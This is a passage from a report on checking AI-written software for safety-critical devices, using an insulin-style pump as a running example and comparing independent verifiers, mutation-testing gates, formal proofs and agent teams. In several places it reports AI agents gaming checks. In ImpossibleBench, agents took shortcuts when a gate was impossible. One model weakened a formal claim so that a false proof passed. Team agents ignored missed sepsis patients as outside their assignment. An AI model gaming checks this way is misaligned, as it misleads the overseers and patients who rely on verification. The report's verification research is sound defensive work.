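Phase A still made the larger contribution. Of the 220 detections in the two-phase runs, 27 came only from Phase A tests, 7 only from Phase B tests, and 186 from both. Phase A also exposed gaps in the specification. The researchers had deliberately left five points open in the documents service. Verifiers that used the same model as the builder but began without the code asked about two of these points in most runs, including whether an empty payment label was valid. The builder and the verifier that began with the code never asked. For the pump,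 such a question could lead someone to ask a nurse before the agent decided alone.

### Checking the tests as well as the program

Few of the verifiers' tests had a wrong expected result, but even a few can block a release. Most of these faulty tests required behavior that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords with unusual characters.

The researchers' own test software caused more trouble. It ran some tests incorrectly, so they failed on every program, including the correct one. This error accounted for 282 of the 323 tests the researchers had first counted as invalid. One clue came from a builder that refused to change its code and explained that the tests had never received their inputs.

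A release gate based on the raw results would have blocked a correct program in 14 of the 15 two-phase runs. After the researchers fixed the error, it would still have done so in 8. The builder therefore needs a way to dispute a failed test, and a person should settle the dispute. Otherwise the builder may "repair" correct code, or someone may start ignoring the verifier.

### Why another provider's model did not help

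The result for GPT-5.5 seems to contradict the evidence that voting gains more when the programs come from more than one model.

Both results can hold because a verifier needs two different strengths, thinking of the right test and not repeating the builder's misreading. The table shows two imaginary verifiers. The first column is close to Sion and April's detection rates, and the second is invented.

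| Verifier | Tests the affected behavior | Repeats the builder's misreading | Catches planted faults | Catches misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 95% | 40% | 95% | 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% |
| Different model | 85% | 20% | 85% | 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% |

The same-model verifier is better at catching planted faults, which involve no misreading, and the different-model verifier is better at catching misreadings. Sion and April measured only how well the verifiers caught planted faults. They also compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been a less thorough tester, as it used little more than half as many tokens as the other model. Voting depends much more on whether programs fail together.

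A company that can afford only one verifier should choose a thorough one. If it can afford two, the second should come from a different provider.

### Mutation testing as a gate

A project can accept AI-written tests only if they catch a set share of small, deliberate changes to the code, called mutants. A program counts the mutants caught, so the agent that wrote the tests does not also judge them.

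The gate stops tests that run the code without checking much. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI-written test suite that reached 100% line and branch coverage but killed only 4% of the mutants. In another case, a mutant of a date-checking function rejected the first day of April. The model's tests often missed this because they tried day 0, which the original and the mutant both reject, and days from 2 upward, which both accept, but not day 1. When the researchers showed the model the surviving mutants and asked for more tests, the share of mutants killed rose to about 89%, across 3,044 mutants of Java functions.

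Language models can also write the mutants. Meta's ACH system generates faults of a chosen kind and then writes tests to catch them. Meta's researchers have studied this approach on privacy-critical code in apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram. A pump maker could ask for faults that drop a dose from the record, which matter more than random changes to the screen layout.

*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes two competing agents. One creates faults that the current tests miss, and the other writes tests to catch them. On real faults from Java projects, the pair's detection rate was 8.6% higher than that of the best earlier language-model method and 50% higher than that of EvoSuite, a conventional test generator.

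Some AI-made mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. If a gate requires a perfect score, the agent then faces an impossible task, and agents in ImpossibleBench took shortcuts in that situation. Chang and colleagues also allow each mutant to change only one line, reasoning that tests sensitive enough to catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones. But a one-line change poorly represents a whole requirement that the programmer forgot.

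Tests with a high mutation score can still miss important faults. In Sion and April's study, the builder's tests killed about 95% of ordinary mutants but detected only 85% of the planted faults.

The most serious limit, which affects any mutation score, is that both systems treat the existing code as correct. If the pump already resets its total on the clock hour, Wang, Xu and colleagues' method repairs or discards a test that expects a refusal at 2:05.

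An engineer can reduce this problem by writing mutants from the requirement instead of the code. For the hourly limit, the engineer writes two small reference programs, one that counts over any sixty-minute period and one that counts by clock hour. The tests must accept the first and reject the second. If they accept both, they don't check the difference, and if they reject the first, they contain the misreading. This method catches only misreadings that someone thought to list.

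### How an untrusted AI can write a trustworthy proof

For a formal proof, engineers write the specification as exact mathematical conditions, and a proof tool checks whether the code always meets them. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a proof covers every input the specification allows, including rare ones like the 256th pass on which the Therac-25 skipped its check.

Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker can be small enough for people to verify separately. Even if one model writes both the code and the proof, its habits can't influence the verdict, because no AI decides whether the proof is valid. (Some proof tools use large automatic solvers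 instead of a small checker, which leaves more software to trust.)

Until recently, formal verification took too much expert work for most projects. Experts spent years proving that the seL4 operating-system kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C do exactly what their specification requires. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

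Claude's proofs establish less than full correctness. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks at 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 MB on a modeled computer. There was little risk of misreading a product requirement, because nobody needs one to know that a library shouldn't crash. But pump software that reliably gives twice the intended dose could pass the same kind of proof.

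### What DO-333 allows

DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, lets an avionics company use proofs in place of some reviews and tests. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs for the A380. A company using DO-333 must use notation with an exact mathematical meaning, justify its claim that its method never proves a false statement, and list and justify its assumptions. It must also show that the formal version of each requirement is correct.

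Proofs can replace many low-level tests, but the company must still run some tests on the aircraft's computer. It also needs another way to find the problems that structural coverage analysis would have revealed, such as missing requirements and code that serves no purpose.

DO-333 predates today's language models but applies to them fairly well. By the logic of tool qualification, an AI that writes a proof needs no qualification if a qualified tool checks the proof. This reasoning doesn't cover an AI that writes the formal requirements, because a proof tool can't check whether they match the English requirements.

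AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* presents GNAT Foundry, a product that pairs AI-written code with requirements and SPARK proofs. SPARK is a restricted form of the Ada programming language, designed so that tools can prove properties of programs. AdaCore has a commercial interest in presenting proof as the answer to untrustworthy AI code, but the proof tool is fixed and is at least a different kind of checker from the model that wrote the code.

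GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype developed with Microsoft Research, divides the work similarly for general software. People agree on what the program should do, a tool called Verus checks the proof, and tests cover the parts that can't be proved.

### A proof that misses an overdose

Suppose each press of the pump's button requests 4 mg. The variable `Total` records how much the patient has received in the past sixty minutes, and another part of the program removes old doses from it. An AI writes this SPARK procedure and its specification:

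```ada
procedure Press (Total : in out Natural; Dose : out Natural)
  with Pre  => Total <= 10,
       Post => Total <= 10
is
begin
   if Total + 4 <= 10 then
      Dose  := 4;
      Total := 4;   -- wrong: should be Total + 4
   else
      Dose := 0;
   end if;
end Press;
```

`Pre` is what must be true before the procedure runs, and `Post` is what must be true afterwards. The proof succeeds because `Post` holds in both cases. If the pump gives a dose, `Total` becomes 4, which is below 10. If it refuses, `Total` doesn't change, and `Pre` guarantees that it was already no more than 10.

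| Press | `Total` before | Dose | `Total` after | Actually delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 mg | 4 | 4 mg |
| 2 | 4 | 4 mg | 4 | 8 mg |
| 3 | 4 | 4 mg | 4 | **12 mg** |

The third press exceeds the limit, and the pump will go on giving 4 mg for as long as the patient presses the button. The specification limits the recorded total but omits the condition that the record must match what the pump delivered:

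Total after = Total before + Dose

With that condition added, the proof fails, because on the second press 4 does not equal 4 + 4. A reviewer could easily miss the omission, since "Total <= 10" looks just like the requirement.

A pump that never delivers anything would satisfy even the stronger specification, so the engineer also has to specify that the pump delivers the dose when the limit allows it.

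### How good are AI-written specifications?

Recent measurements suggest that models often write specifications with such gaps. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) had models turn 581 programming problems into formal specifications, then tested each specification on correct and incorrect examples. Many of the incorrect examples came from inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% of the specifications right. Other leading models got 51–58% right, though they could often write correct code for the problems they had specified incorrectly. An AI judge missed 26% of the failures that the examples exposed.

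Passing a proof tool is even weaker evidence. *Spec-Harness* (2026) examined 14,934 AI-written specifications that had passed and found that 25.7% placed no condition on the program. Others accepted wrong outputs. For a function that removes the minus sign from a number, a typical specification from one method covered only three inputs that the model had seen.

An agent that works until the proof succeeds can also make it succeed by weakening the claim. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a model that had to formalize the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model specified that x was a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim applies to no value of x and the proof succeeds. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, but here they argue against trusting its results too easily.

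The most relevant study for safety-critical software is *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave three models a requirement and a C program without saying whether the program was correct. A faithful specification should make the proof fail on a wrong program. Across 903 wrong programs, only about a quarter of the specifications were clearly faithful.

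| Model | Correct programs that passed | Wrong programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% |

If half of a company's programs were wrong, about one in eight of those that passed a check against specifications written by GPT-5.5 would be wrong. With specifications written by GPT-5.4-mini, nearly two in five would be. In most of the false passes, the model had copied the program's wrong behavior into the specification. The researchers had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so a careful user may get lower error rates.

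Hiding the code from the AI helps when it writes tests, but when it writes specifications, far fewer proofs succeed. For correct programs, 9% of the specifications written without the code led to a successful proof, compared with 18% when the model saw both the requirement and the code, and 23% when it saw only the code. Proof tools need details such as what stays true on each pass through a loop, and those depend on the code. It is probably safest to write the conditions that express the requirement first, freeze them, and only then let the AI see the code and add the details. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried a version of this with a single model. It made little difference by itself but did better with added rounds of repair. The repairs improved GPT-5.5's results on correct programs but slightly worsened them on incorrect ones.

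In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the requirements for nine aerospace control systems from Lockheed Martin. The method reached 46.5% accuracy, about the same as a NASA tool that needs more manual work, but the models sometimes misread requirements. Newer models would presumably do better.

Engineers can test a specification before trusting it. *VerusEval* (2026) describes a way to prove whether an AI-written specification is stronger or weaker than a trusted one. A pump maker without a trusted version could instead try to prove that a program known to be wrong, such as one that counts clock hours, meets the specification. If the proof succeeds, the specification is too weak.

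### When no agent checks the whole system

Dividing work among several agents can leave nobody responsible for the finished product, even though it seems to add independence. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams at writing software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

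The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting the 95% target meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost limit.

The teams' software caught fewer cases than the single agents' software, by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 for the two weaker models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program and notice the missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem and often treated it as outside their assignment. When the researchers adjusted for these behaviors, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4.

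Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, usually helped. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The specification didn't lead to more testing, but it seems to have made the agents more cautious.

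A second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, gave smaller gaps of 3 to 17 points. The same combination again worked best, but the agents' failure to take responsibility explained less of the gap. Both experiments measured how agents weigh safety against another goal, not whether they can find a fault, and software could get a perfect safety score by treating every patient for sepsis.

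A safety lead is also not an independent verifier, because it belongs to the building team, runs on the same model and repairs what it finds, which Sion and April's verifier is not allowed to do. A project that uses a team of agents should have both a lead, to make sure that somebody runs the whole pump, and a verifier, to check the result without having helped to build it.

### What each method costs and catches

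Running a separate verifier that uses 126,000 tokens would probably cost a few dollars at most at typical prices, though a real pump's software is much larger than Sion and April's services. The contract costs more because an engineer has to read it. If it had 200 claims and each took ten minutes, reading it would take about 33 hours, compared with 160 hours for all the pump's code and tests.

Mutation testing mostly takes computer time. With 5,000 mutants and a test suite that runs in two minutes, the testing would take about 167 hours on one computer or less than two hours on a hundred. Tests that need a real pump are harder to speed up. People also have to examine the surviving mutants. If 250 survived and each took five minutes to examine, that would add about 21 hours of human work.

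AI has reduced the cost of the part of formal proof that used to take experts years. The remaining cost is finding people who can read a formal specification well enough to notice a missing condition. An AI safety lead adds little beyond the extra tokens it uses.

The comparison below is a judgment based on how the methods work as well as on the experiments.

| Error | Specification-first verifier | Mutation gate | Formal proof | Safety lead |
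|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tests leave correct behavior unchecked | Often catches it | Catches much of it | Makes some tests unnecessary | May notice |
| Only the builder misreads the requirement | Catches it if it tests that case | Misses it | Catches it if the specification is right | May notice |
| The code works only for the visible tests | Catches it if its own tests stay hidden | Usually misses it | Catches it if the specification is complete | May notice |
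| The parts don't work together | Catches it if it tests the whole system | Usually misses it | Catches it if the specification covers the whole system | Most likely to help |
| Every AI misreads the requirement the same way | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The requirement itself is wrong | May raise a question | Misses it | Misses it | May raise a question |

The easiest remedy for a misreading that every AI shares is a worked example from someone who knows how the device is used. A nurse could specify that if the pump gives 10 mg at 1:50, it must not give a second dose if the button is pressed at 2:05. The verifier can run that example as a test, the mutation gate can require the tests to agree with it, and an engineer can check that the formal specification forbids the second dose.
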